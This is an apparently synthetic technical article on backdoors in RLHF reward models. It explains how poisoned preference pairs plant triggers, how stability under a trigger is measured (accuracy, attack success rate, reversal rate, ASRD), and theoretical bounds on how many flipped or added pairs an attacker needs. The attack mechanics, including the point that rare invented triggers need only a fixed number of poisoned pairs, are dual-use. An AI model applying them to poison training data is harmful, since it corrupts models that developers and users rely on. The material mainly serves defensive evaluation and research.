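# Backdoor consistency of reward models: poisoned preference data and the stability of a reward model's judgements under triggers

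## Reward models, preference data and backdoors

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score estimating how much people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a second model, usually a chatbot. This makes the comparisons a target for attackers. By adding or altering comparisons, an attacker can produce a reward model that ranks answers normally in almost all cases but scores the worse answer higher whenever a particular word, phrase or style appears. Backdoor consistency is how consistently a reward model ranks answers with and without such a feature when it should not affect the ranking.

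Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, version of November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a network that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be verified. Preference training covers the rest, such as style and tastes that are hard to put into numbers, for which the developer has to rely on somebody's opinion.

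### One comparison's way through training

For example, a prompt might ask how to keep sliced apples from turning brown. Answer A recommends a little lemon juice and the fridge, while answer B recommends a sunny windowsill. A person reads both and picks A. The prompt and the two answers, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, form a preference pair.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained network to imitate example answers. The fine-tuned network then writes the answers that people compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The data for supervised fine-tuning covered some 13,000 prompts and the comparison data some 33,000. For each prompt in the comparison data, a contractor ranked between four and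 nine answers. Each ranking breaks down into training pairs, with six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine.

To build the reward model, OpenAI took the fine-tuned network, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and trained what remained to output a number. In the last stage, the model being trained (the policy) answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The InstructGPT data for this stage contained 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In this design, the apple comparison and any error in it influence the policy only through the reward model's scores.

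### The Bradley–Terry loss

People supply comparisons, while the policy needs scores. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes it as the backbone of reward modelling. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Call the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score the margin. The predicted probability of the human choice is then σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small, on average, over all pairs:

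loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

| Margin | Probability of the human choice | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A margin of +2 means that the reward model ranks the pair as the person did, and the loss is close to zero. At 0 the model scores both responses equally. At −2 it ranks them the opposite way from the person, and the loss is about seventeen times what it was at +2. The last column shows how strongly each pair affects the network's weights during training. A pair with a margin of −2 has about seven times the effect of one at +2. Training therefore responds most to pairs that contradict what the model has already learned, including pairs with falsified labels.

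The loss also doesn't constrain the absolute level of a reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates the known result that two reward functions predict the same preferences if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding five points to the score of every possible answer to the apple question changes no margin. Because only the differences between scores carry information about preference, tests of a reward model have to measure those differences.

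### From scores to a policy: PPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It does not maximise the reward model's score alone. The policy also pays a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, so that the quantity it maximises for an answer is

score − β × (log probability of the answer now − log probability of the answer at the start)

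where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the policy now gives ten times as readily as the starting model did costs it about 2.3β points. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. It limits how far the policy moves. It offers no check on whether the scores point in the right direction.

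The same paper describes the optimal policy for this training. Its odds of giving A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(margin/β), where the margin here is A's score minus B's. With β = 1, a margin of +2 multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.4, and a margin of −2 divides them by 7.4. Real training runs may not reach this optimum, but the formula shows how reversing the margin would change a policy that did.

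Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the formula that gives the best policy from the scores, so that the policy gives the scores. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The prompt-only term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drift remains implicit in the comparison with the starting model. Because DPO has no separate reward model, a falsified pair affects the policy directly, and defenders have no reward model to examine before training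 the policy.

### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives standard definitions. Data poisoning is an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In label flipping, a restricted form of poisoning, the adversary can change only the labels, which in a preference pair means swapping the chosen and rejected answers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the adversary has altered or added. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The taxonomy lists human feedback among the stages of training exposed to poisoning, because developers may deliberately gather it from many people.

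The Bradley–Terry loss shows why a backdoor can form. Suppose that a small share of the comparisons contain the word "marigold" in the prompt and mark the worse answer as chosen. A reward model trained on honest pairs gives the apple question a margin of +2 in favour of lemon juice. If the same pair appears with "marigold" in the prompt and the sunny windowsill marked as chosen, the margin is −2 and the gradient is large. Training could reduce the loss on the poisoned pairs by raising the scores of bad answers in general, but the model would then fit thousands of honest pairs less well. Making the score depend on "marigold" also reduces that loss, and it barely affects the honest pairs because they hardly ever contain the word.

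Ordinary test pairs rarely contain the trigger word either, so a backdoored model can score as well on them as a sound one and go undetected. Vassilev and colleagues, who use "trojan" and "backdoor pattern" interchangeably, include rarity in their definition because a trigger that appeared often in normal use would damage the system's everyday behaviour and arouse suspicion.

### A trigger in the prompt and a trigger in an answer

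An attacker can tie the planted behaviour to the prompt or to the answer, and these are different faults. Both answers share the prompt, so a meaningless addition to it should not change their ranking. If the apple question ends with a stray "marigold", lemon juice is still the better advice. Some additions should change the ranking, such as a request to answer in French, which is a good reason to prefer the French answer. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied the prompt-side kind and wrote the attacker's aim as a pair of inequalities, in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one without the trigger and lower when the trigger is in the prompt.

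A trigger in one answer adds a bonus to that answer's score. Putting "marigold" at the start of the windowsill advice does not improve the advice, and the odd word may make it slightly worse, but a backdoored model still gives it extra points. The invented margins below (answer A's score minus answer B's) show idealised versions of both faults, with an answer-side bonus of about three points.

| Where "marigold" appears | Stable model | Model with a prompt-side backdoor | Model with an answer-side backdoor |
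|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| In the prompt | +2.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| In answer B (windowsill) only | +2.1 | +2.1 | −1.0 |
| In answer A (lemon juice) only | +1.9 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| In both answers | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The stable model's scores hardly change when the trigger word is added. The prompt-side backdoor reverses the ranking whenever the word is in the question. A careless test can more easily miss the answer-side backdoor. If the word is in the better answer, the ranking stays right for the wrong reason, and if it is in both answers, the bonus cancels and the model looks sound. The backdoor is visible only in the row where the word is in the worse answer.

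The two faults also require different computations from the network. A prompt-side trigger that raised or lowered every score equally would not change the margin between two answers, because the shift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. To reverse a ranking, the trigger's effect has to depend on the content of the answers, so the network must still distinguish good advice from bad and then score the bad advice higher. The network can add an answer-side bonus without assessing content.

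During policy training, a prompt-side backdoor affects the policy only on prompts that contain the trigger, whereas an answer-side bonus is available on every prompt. The policy could learn to write the trigger word itself, but only if it happens to write the word during training and is rewarded for it.

### Adversarial inputs and label noise

A reward model can also fail under small changes to its input text even if nobody has poisoned its training data. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misbehave at deployment. The attacker searches for a change that makes a trained model fail, often a new one for each input. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data but does not have to search after training, because one known trigger is supposed to work wherever it appears. Rando and Tramèr draw the same contrast for chatbots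 between jailbreaks, which people find by trial or optimisation, and a planted word that they can add to any prompt.

Ordinary label noise also enters through the training data, but nobody plants it and it isn't tied to a trigger. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the RLHF Book's lecture notes that human preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. Such noise shrinks margins but usually doesn't change their sign. If three in four people prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about +1.1, which is smaller than unanimous judges would produce but still positive. Poisoned labels are all reversed, and only where the trigger is present, so the loss on those pairs keeps falling as the triggered margin becomes more negative. Noise does make poisoning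 harder to detect, because when honest people disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, one odd label is weak evidence of an attack.

### Where the notion comes from

The idea of testing reward models for consistency under backdoor attack comes from an appendix to *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The body of the paper tests consistency in general. It takes two similar-looking instructions that need different answers, such as one asking what RAM stands for and one asking about ROM, and checks whether the reward model matches each answer to its own instruction. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, an open language model, picked the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.8% for people. The same models reached 75.6% on ordinary test comparisons, so their accuracy on the usual test was a poor guide to this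 ability.

Two appendices cover attacks. In the first, on adversarial consistency, Shen and colleagues altered characters and words in the answers given to trained reward models. Accuracy fell as the alterations accumulated, though larger models were more robust. In the second, on backdoors, they planted triggers in the training data's answers and reported high attack success rates. The conference version of the paper (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists this appendix as "Backdoor consistency of RM". *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in RLHF, cites another early attack on reward models, by Shi and colleagues, also from 2023.

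"Consistency" means two things here. In the RAM and ROM test, a good reward model must change its scores when a small change in wording changes the meaning. It must also keep its ranking when a trigger is added, since the meaning stays the same. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. Shen and colleagues found that the first kind of consistency carries over to the policy. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the chatbot trained with the more consistent reward model in 42.2% of cases and the one trained with the standard model in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. That comparison involved no triggers, so it does not show whether a planted fault passes from the reward model to the policy in the same way.

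## How stability under a trigger is measured

To measure the effect of a trigger they have planted, researchers usually take preference pairs that the reward model did not see in training, score them with and without the trigger, and compare the margins. Below, m is a pair's margin without the trigger, m′ is its margin with the trigger, and N is the number of test pairs.

### Clean and triggered accuracy

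Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Triggered accuracy is the same share after the researcher has added the trigger.

clean accuracy = (number of pairs with m > 0) / N

triggered accuracy = (number of pairs with m′ > 0) / N

Rando and Tramèr computed both on about 2,200 pairs, adding the trigger to every prompt. The first three columns give some of their results for reward models with 7 billion parameters. The last column is an estimate derived from those results.

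| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Estimated share of rankings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 97% |

A backdoor that reverses every ranking also corrects the ones the model had wrong, so triggered accuracy would not fall to zero. A model with a clean accuracy of 74.1% misjudges 25.9% of the pairs without the trigger, so full inversion would give it a triggered accuracy of about 26%. The model with 10% poisoning comes within about a point of that.

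The same reasoning gives an estimate for partial backdoors. Let c be the clean accuracy, t the triggered accuracy and f the share of rankings that the trigger reverses, and assume that right and wrong judgements reverse equally often. The correct judgements under the trigger are then the right ones that stayed put plus the wrong ones that flipped:

t = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)f = c − f(2c − 1)

f = (c − t) / (2c − 1)

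For 0.5% poisoning, the estimated share of reversed rankings is (0.745 − 0.425) / 0.49, or about 65%. For 10%, it is (0.741 − 0.272) / 0.482, or about 97%. On this assumption, a triggered accuracy of 42.5% means that about two thirds of the rankings were reversed, even though it is close to chance. The formula is little use for a reward model whose clean accuracy is near 50%, because reversing its rankings would barely change its accuracy.

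### Attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead, and they don't all count the same thing. Shen and colleagues put the trigger into the rejected answer of each test pair and counted how often the reward model then preferred that answer:

attack success rate = (number of pairs in which the rejected answer with the trigger outscores the chosen answer) / N

Ties aside, this success rate is one minus the triggered accuracy when the trigger is in the worse answer. Even a trigger with no effect would have a success rate above zero, because the model already prefers the rejected answer in some pairs. In the experiment with a one-word trigger, the poisoned LLaMA-7B models had an average clean accuracy of 74.6% over four datasets, so this baseline was 25.4%. The reported average success rate was 85.5%. If the trigger can only raise the score of the answer that contains it,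 pairs that the model already misjudged stay misjudged, and the trigger reversed (85.5 − 25.4) / 74.6, or about 81%, of the correct judgements.

The highest possible success rate also depends on whether the trigger is in the prompt or the answer. An answer-side trigger can reach 100%. A prompt-side trigger that inverts every ranking of a model with 74.1% clean accuracy reaches only 74.1%, because it also corrects the rankings the model previously got wrong. A success rate of 73% would therefore mean an almost complete backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's prompt-side set-up, but in Shen and colleagues' answer-side set-up it would mean that slightly under two thirds of the model's correct judgements had reversed.

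Studies of language models measure a backdoor's success rate by what the model writes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) defines it as the share of triggered prompts on which a question-answering model adopts a wrong answer suggested by the user, and gives a rate near 100% for a working backdoor. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) uses the share of responses that a safety classifier labels harmful, measured on the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. Comparing these two figures shows whether the model has become less safe in general or misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

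### Margins under the trigger

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. If a trigger cuts a margin from +2 to +0.1, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but the predicted probability of the human choice drops from 0.88 to 0.52. A policy trained against those scores would get almost as much reward for the worse answer as for the better one.

Rando and Tramèr therefore also plotted the margins. Each test pair is a point, with its untriggered margin m on the horizontal axis and its triggered margin m′ on the vertical axis. The points lie along a rising line if the model is stable, since the trigger barely changes the margins, and along a falling line if it is fully inverted. Pairs that the model judges correctly without the trigger but incorrectly with it are in the lower right quarter of the plot.

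The plot can distinguish two faults that may produce the same triggered accuracy. If a trigger made the reward model's scores unrelated to the quality of the answers, the points would form a shapeless cloud and triggered accuracy would be about 50%. A partial inversion of the scores could produce the same accuracy, but the points would slope downwards. Rando and Tramèr found a strong positive correlation for the unpoisoned models and an increasingly negative one as the poisoning rate rose. Some of the lowest triggered margins came from the pairs on which the models had been most confident without the trigger. This suggests that the poisoned models could still distinguish good answers from bad but had learned to reverse their scores. Because both axes are normalised, the plots don't show the size of the change in reward points.

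Scores can also shift with little change in accuracy in models not known to be poisoned. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of ten leading reward models in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as adding typos or spaces around punctuation. Some alterations barely changed the accuracy but drastically changed the raw scores. They suspect that such changes could destabilise reinforcement learning. However, part of the shift may be the same for both answers, and that part does not change the margin between their scores.

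### Preference instability

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) offers a more general definition, which treats a backdoor trigger as one of several kinds of harmless change. It starts from an idealised human reward function h, which stands for how much people actually value an answer. A change to a preference pair preserves its meaning if the answers keep their substance and people would rank them the same way before and after:

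h(chosen) > h(rejected), both without the change and with it

A reward model shows preference instability on that pair if at least one such change exists for which

m > 0 and m′ < 0

In other words, the model ranked the pair correctly and a change that should not matter turned the ranking around. The corresponding measure is the reversal rate, which leaves out every pair that the model misjudged from the start:

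reversal rate = (number of pairs with m > 0 and m′ < 0) / (number of pairs with m > 0)

The paper applies this measure to the reward model that Rando and Tramèr published with 10% poisoning. The model initially judged about 1,709 of 2,312 test pairs correctly, an accuracy of 73.9%. The trigger reversed 1,580 of those correct judgements, a reversal rate of 92.5%.

This is somewhat lower than the 97% estimated above from the two accuracies, and the assumption behind the estimate could explain the gap. The table shows three ways a model could go from 741 correct judgements in 1,000 to 272.

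| What the trigger does | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total reversed | Right under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses right judgements only | 469 | 0 | 469 | 272 |
| Reverses 92.5% of right judgements | 685 | 216 | 901 | 272 |
| Reverses right and wrong judgements equally often | 721 | 252 | 973 | 272 |

All three models have the same clean and triggered accuracy, although the last reverses more than twice as many rankings as the first. If the 92.5% also held for Rando and Tramèr's own test, the trigger would have corrected about 83% of the wrong judgements, and the share of all rankings reversed would be 90% instead of 97%. Wrong judgements plausibly flip less reliably because they tend to have small margins, and a trigger that inverts the scores imperfectly may not change the sign of a small margin.

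The two tests also had slightly different initial accuracies, 73.9% and 74.1%, so the test pairs or the way the models processed them probably differed. Rando and Tramèr appended the trigger to the prompt, while the later paper inserted it just before the marker that opens the assistant's final turn. These positions are nearly the same, but small differences in formatting around the trigger could change a few rankings where the scores are close. In both tests, the trigger still reversed most of the model's rankings.

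The definition requires only that some harmless change reverses the judgement, so researchers can search for one that does. For the backdoor, the researchers tried one known word once per pair. For paraphrases, they used the reward model's own gradients to find its most sensitive words and had a language model rewrite those words, stopping when the ranking flipped or after 15 rounds. They also appended warnings to the better answer and praise to the worse one, trying up to five combinations and stopping at the first that worked. On the same data, the paraphrases reversed between 38% and 53% of the correct judgements of three reward models that had not been deliberately poisoned, and the appended phrases reversed between 33% and 76%. These rates are not comparable with the rate for a single fixed trigger, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a reversal. If each of five independent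 attempts had a 10% chance of flipping a pair, at least one would succeed 41% of the time.

The definition also depends on the claim that people would keep their ranking when the trigger is added. This is hard to dispute when the trigger is a meaningless word in the prompt, but more debatable when it is a warning attached to the better answer, because a reader who doesn't know the subject could reasonably take the warning as information.

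### An unpoisoned model and the same trigger

To attribute a reversal to poisoning, researchers need to know what the trigger does to a model that never saw poisoned data. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, showed how misleading a result can be without this comparison. They studied text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as positive and negative film reviews, and proposed the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

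ASRD = | success rate on the poisoned model − success rate on the unpoisoned model |

The attack success rates of the poisoned and unpoisoned models are measured on the same triggered test set. The difference between them, the ASRD, matters most when the trigger is a style. For one classifier of film reviews, rewriting the text as poetry gave a success rate of 93.4% on the poisoned model and 79.5% on the unpoisoned one, so the ASRD was only 13.9 points. On a hate speech dataset, the same style gave 90.0% on the poisoned model and 88.6% on the unpoisoned one. With a rare word as the trigger, the rates for film reviews were 100% and 8.9%, so almost all of the effect was due to the backdoor.

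Shen, Jiang and colleagues found two reasons for the high rates on unpoisoned models. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled anything in the training data, and the classifiers misclassified them. In other cases the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the category the attacker wanted was correct. Both can happen with reward models, since rewriting an answer in another style may make it better or worse.

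Rando and Tramèr ran this control, and the first row of the accuracy table shows that their trigger had practically no effect on an unpoisoned model. The 2023 paper on reward inconsistency reports no attack success rate for its unpoisoned reward models, although its first author, Lingfeng Shen, was also first author of the paper that introduced the ASRD. Shen and colleagues used words of praise as triggers, and appended praise and warnings readily reverse the judgements of unpoisoned models, so some of the reported success may have come from the wording rather than the poisoning.

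A control cannot show that someone planted a large effect deliberately. In the mathematics questions used by Wu and colleagues, every chosen answer put its result in a box and every rejected answer put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The format behaved much like a trigger, but the cause was probably an accidental pattern in the models' training data.

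### Several triggers, several positions

Rando and Tramèr's test would miss a trigger that raises the score of the answer containing it, and Shen and colleagues' test would miss a trigger in the prompt that reverses the model's preference. A thorough test therefore places each candidate trigger in the prompt, in the worse answer alone and in the better answer alone, and varies its position within the text.

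Measuring stability also requires different kinds of changes, because a model's stability under one change is evidently a poor guide to its stability under others. Among the seven reward models in *reWordBench* that output scores directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

Wu and colleagues state their requirement for each pair separately, and it applies whether or not the model was right to begin with:

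(m > 0) is true exactly when (m′ > 0) is true

The share of pairs that meet this condition is the most direct measure of backdoor consistency because it reflects reversals in both directions. The reversal rate counts only right judgements that become wrong, and the fall in accuracy, which *reWordBench* reports, lets opposite reversals cancel out. Suppose a trigger makes 50 right judgements wrong and 50 wrong judgements right in a set of 1,000 pairs. Accuracy stays the same, and the reversal rate includes only the first 50. Pairs that the model judged wrongly without the trigger also help to identify the fault. If the trigger corrects most of them, the model is inverting its preferences, whereas if it corrects hardly any, the trigger is more likely to be adding a bonus to the worse answer.

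Small differences in any of these figures mean little. With 2,200 pairs, sampling error alone could shift an accuracy of 74% by almost two points in either direction. The poisoned models in the table score about a point higher on clean pairs than the unpoisoned one, but that difference is too small to suggest that poisoning improved them.

### What ordinary testing can miss

A backdoor has little effect on accuracy in an ordinary test because the trigger hardly ever occurs. Suppose that one test pair in 10,000 contains the trigger and that the backdoor inverts the ranking of every such pair. By the formula above, a reward model with 74.1% clean accuracy would lose about 0.005 percentage points. A test set of 2,200 pairs would probably contain no triggered pairs.

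A sound model and a competently poisoned one are thus about equally likely to score well, so a good score doesn't help tell them apart. Even faults that nobody has hidden have little effect on ordinary accuracy. When Shen and colleagues gave their reward models extra training on pairs like the RAM and ROM questions, accuracy on that test rose by more than ten points, to 64.2%, but accuracy on the usual comparisons rose by only one point.

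A single confirmed reversal pattern, with a proper control, can show that a model has a backdoor, but a failure to find one applies only to the triggers tested. In the test procedure in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the result when the ranking survives is therefore "model not backdoored for this trigger". The researchers could use this procedure because Rando and Tramèr had published the trigger word. A developer who suspects poisoning in purchased or crowdsourced comparisons usually does not know the trigger and would have to guess.

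Guessing is feasible only for the simplest triggers. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary might contain 30,000 of them. Testing each token on 100 preference pairs would require scoring 3 million triggered pairs, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. For sequences of two tokens the number rises to 90 billion, and for three tokens to 2,700 trillion. A writing style or sentence structure can also serve as a trigger, and these can't be enumerated from a vocabulary.

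## Theory: how many changed labels a backdoor needs

A simplified calculation gives a first estimate of how many preference pairs an attacker needs for a backdoor. It is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it assumes that the reward model can give triggered pairs their own margin, m, without changing its scores on any other pair.

### One trigger with its own margin

Suppose that the training data contain c triggered pairs with the correct label and f triggered pairs with a flipped label. Each correct pair adds −log σ(m) to the Bradley–Terry loss, and each flipped pair adds −log σ(−m). The part of the loss that depends on m is therefore

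loss(m) = −c log σ(m) − f log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is zero where f σ(m) = c σ(−m). Since σ(m)/σ(−m) equals e^m, the loss is lowest at

m = ln(c/f)

The formula does not include pairs without the trigger, so adding more of them would not change m. The table shows the result for 212 flipped pairs, which would be 0.5% of a dataset of 42,400 pairs and 0.05% of a dataset of 424,000.

| Correct triggered pairs | Margin with the lowest loss | Predicted preference for the right answer |
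|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the loss keeps falling as m falls | Approaches 0% |
| 53 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 212 | 0 | 50% |
| 848 | +1.39 | 80% |

This is why an attacker needs fewer flipped pairs for a rare trigger than for a common word. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a word that occurs in one pair in 10,000 appears in about ten correct pairs, and 40 flipped pairs would push the margin to −1.39. A word that occurs in 5% of pairs appears in 5,000 correct ones, and the same margin would take 20,000 flipped pairs. If the dataset doubles, the number of correct pairs containing the common word doubles, and so does the number of flipped pairs the attacker needs. For an invented word, c stays at zero however much honest data the developer collects. In this model, the attacker therefore has to poison a fixed share of the data if the trigger is common, but only a fixed number of pairs if it is absent from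 the honest data.

Ordinary disagreement among annotators reduces the number of flipped pairs an attacker needs when the trigger is common. If 1,000 honest pairs contain the trigger word and all their labels are correct, the attacker needs 1,000 flipped pairs to bring the margin to zero. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the honest pairs split 750 to 250, and 500 flipped pairs are enough.

### Where the calculation fails

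Real networks do not hold a separate margin for each word. A triggered pair shares most of its features with ordinary pairs, so before any poisoning the apple question with "marigold" in it would get roughly the usual +2. Developers also use regularisation, which discourages large changes to the weights. Both effects can be represented by a penalty of (λ/2)(m₀ − m)² for moving the triggered margin away from its ordinary value m₀. With no correct triggered pairs, the loss is then lowest where

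f σ(m) = λ(m₀ − m)

and the margin reaches zero at f = 2λm₀. With m₀ = 2 and λ = 10, ten flipped pairs lower the margin only to about 1.2, 40 bring it to zero and 212 take it to about −1.6. There is now a minimum number of flipped pairs, which the first formula lacked.

The minimum number of changed labels does not depend on the size of the dataset if the training loss is a sum over pairs. If the developer instead averages the loss over all N pairs and keeps the penalty λ fixed, λ is in effect multiplied by N, and the minimum becomes a fixed share of the data.

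Short training also sets a minimum number of flipped pairs, because each example moves the weights only a little. Suppose each flipped pair lowers the triggered margin m by 0.05 × σ(m), which is never more than 0.05. Lowering the margin from +2 to zero would then take about 57 flipped pairs, each seen once. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, would double that number.

### Theory that includes a trigger

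Formal work on triggers mostly concerns classifiers. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small model exactly. The data form two bell-shaped clusters, and the attacker shifts a share π of one cluster by a distance α in a trigger direction and gives those points the other cluster's label. If the classifier is linear, the attack's success depends on πα². If the classifier has also learned a quadratic feature along the trigger direction, success depends on πα⁴. To offset a hundredfold cut in the poisoned share, the attacker must therefore make the trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the one with the quadratic feature. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same advantage for the attacker when the network learned its own features.

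Accuracy on clean data changes only by a term proportional to π², because to first order the poison shifts the margins of the two clean clusters by opposite amounts and the effects on accuracy cancel. This holds in both regimes and helps explain why a backdoor can be hard to detect with an ordinary test set.

These formulas depend on the share of examples that are poisoned, not the number. If an attacker keeps the number fixed while the clean data grow twentyfold, the trigger has to become about 2.1 times as strong with feature learning and 4.5 times as strong without it. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies another model of a classifier and reports that a larger poisoned share can help the classifier learn a weak trigger but make it learn a strong one less well.

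### Bounds on flipped labels

The theorems about preference data concern overall behaviour instead. The attacker picks a target policy, and the question is how few changes make training produce it. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious annotator who can change labels but not the prompts or answers. They assume that the reward model computes n fixed features of each answer and learns only how to weight them, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the attacker can set the probability of each label anywhere between 0 and 1.

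Let Φ be the table of feature differences between the two answers in each of the N pairs, θ_O the list of honest label probabilities and θ_A a list that produces the attacker's target. The labels influence the trained weights only through the product Φθ. Any change ζ to the honest labels therefore has the same effect as the original attack if

Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

and the attacker can look for the cheapest one. Write d for the part of θ_A − θ_O that affects the reward model at all, which is its projection onto the rows of Φ. If cost is the total change in the label probabilities, then

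Σdᵢ² / max|dᵢ| ≤ minimum cost ≤ Σ|θ_A − θ_O|

If adding d to the honest labels keeps them all between 0 and 1, the upper limit drops to Σ|dᵢ| when that is smaller. In simulations, the lower limit was about a quarter to a third of Σ|dᵢ|, and the number of changed labels needed fell between that limit and Σ|dᵢ|.

The attacker can change fewer labels when there are many more pairs than features, because many different sets of labels then produce the same reward model. With a richer set of features, the attacker has to change more labels. Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. It needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs, and 8% to 13% fewer on one of 73,907 pairs. They found no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which is smaller than the number of features for two of the three models and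 close to it for the third. Some of these reductions also weakened the attack. For the smallest model on the largest dataset, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%.

These tests used DPO to train whole networks, whereas the bounds above assume fixed features. If a network can change its features during training, an attacker may need to change far fewer labels in the worst case. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic as a forecast, since training may not reach the solution the attacker wants.

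Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse flips under DPO. Their starting point follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. A flip replaces −log σ(m) with −log σ(−m), and the difference between the two is exactly m. They assume a log-linear policy, in which an answer's log probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The margin is then linear in the weights, so each flip shifts the gradient of the loss by the same vector at every point in training. A successful attack has to choose flips whose vectors cancel g, the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. When no feature vector is longer than 1, this requires

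number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − ε) / 2β

where ε is the error that the attacker will tolerate and β is DPO's penalty strength. Because g is a sum over the clean pairs, the bound tends to grow with the dataset when the target contradicts honest labels.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with K flips can work. One of them is

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

Here B is the largest shift that a single flip can cause, and μ, between 0 and 1, is the greatest overlap in direction between any two shifts. If the attacker needs a total shift of 10B, the condition rules out attacks with fewer than 10 flips when μ is 1 and fewer than 100 when μ is 0. Datasets full of similar comparisons therefore offer less protection than varied ones of the same size. A successful attack may not exist even when the condition fails, and finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally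 hard in general.

The attacker's target could be a backdoored model, but these results show a limit on creating one by flipping labels alone. Flipping a label can change the weights only along features that differ between the two answers in some training pair. If no pair contains the trigger, no set of flips can teach the model to respond to it. An annotator who controls only labels therefore has to use a word or style already in the data, and the honest pairs that contain it counteract the flips. An attacker who can add or edit text can introduce a word that is absent from the data, so no honest pairs counteract the poisoned ones.

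### Bounds on added pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds new pairs. They also aim at a whole policy and use no trigger. Rewards are linear in fixed features, and the attacker knows the training set-up and can write pairs with any desired feature difference, which is a generous assumption for text. For a reward model followed by policy training with a drift penalty, and for single-turn answers, one of their results reduces, apart from rounding, to

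smallest sufficient number ≤ (λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278

where n is now the number of clean pairs, λ the strength of regularisation and ω the reward weights that yield the target policy. The constant 0.278 is the maximum of x/(1 + e^x). With ‖ω‖ = 1, the right-hand side exceeds seven added pairs for every clean one, so as an estimate of the real cost it is very loose.

For DPO they also prove a lower bound, which is roughly

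number needed ≥ (λ / 0.278)(‖θ − θ₀‖ − √ε′)² − n

with θ the target policy's weights, θ₀ the starting policy's and ε′ a tolerance. If λ = 1, the distance between the two is 10 and the tolerance is negligible, the first term is about 360. With more than 360 clean pairs the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

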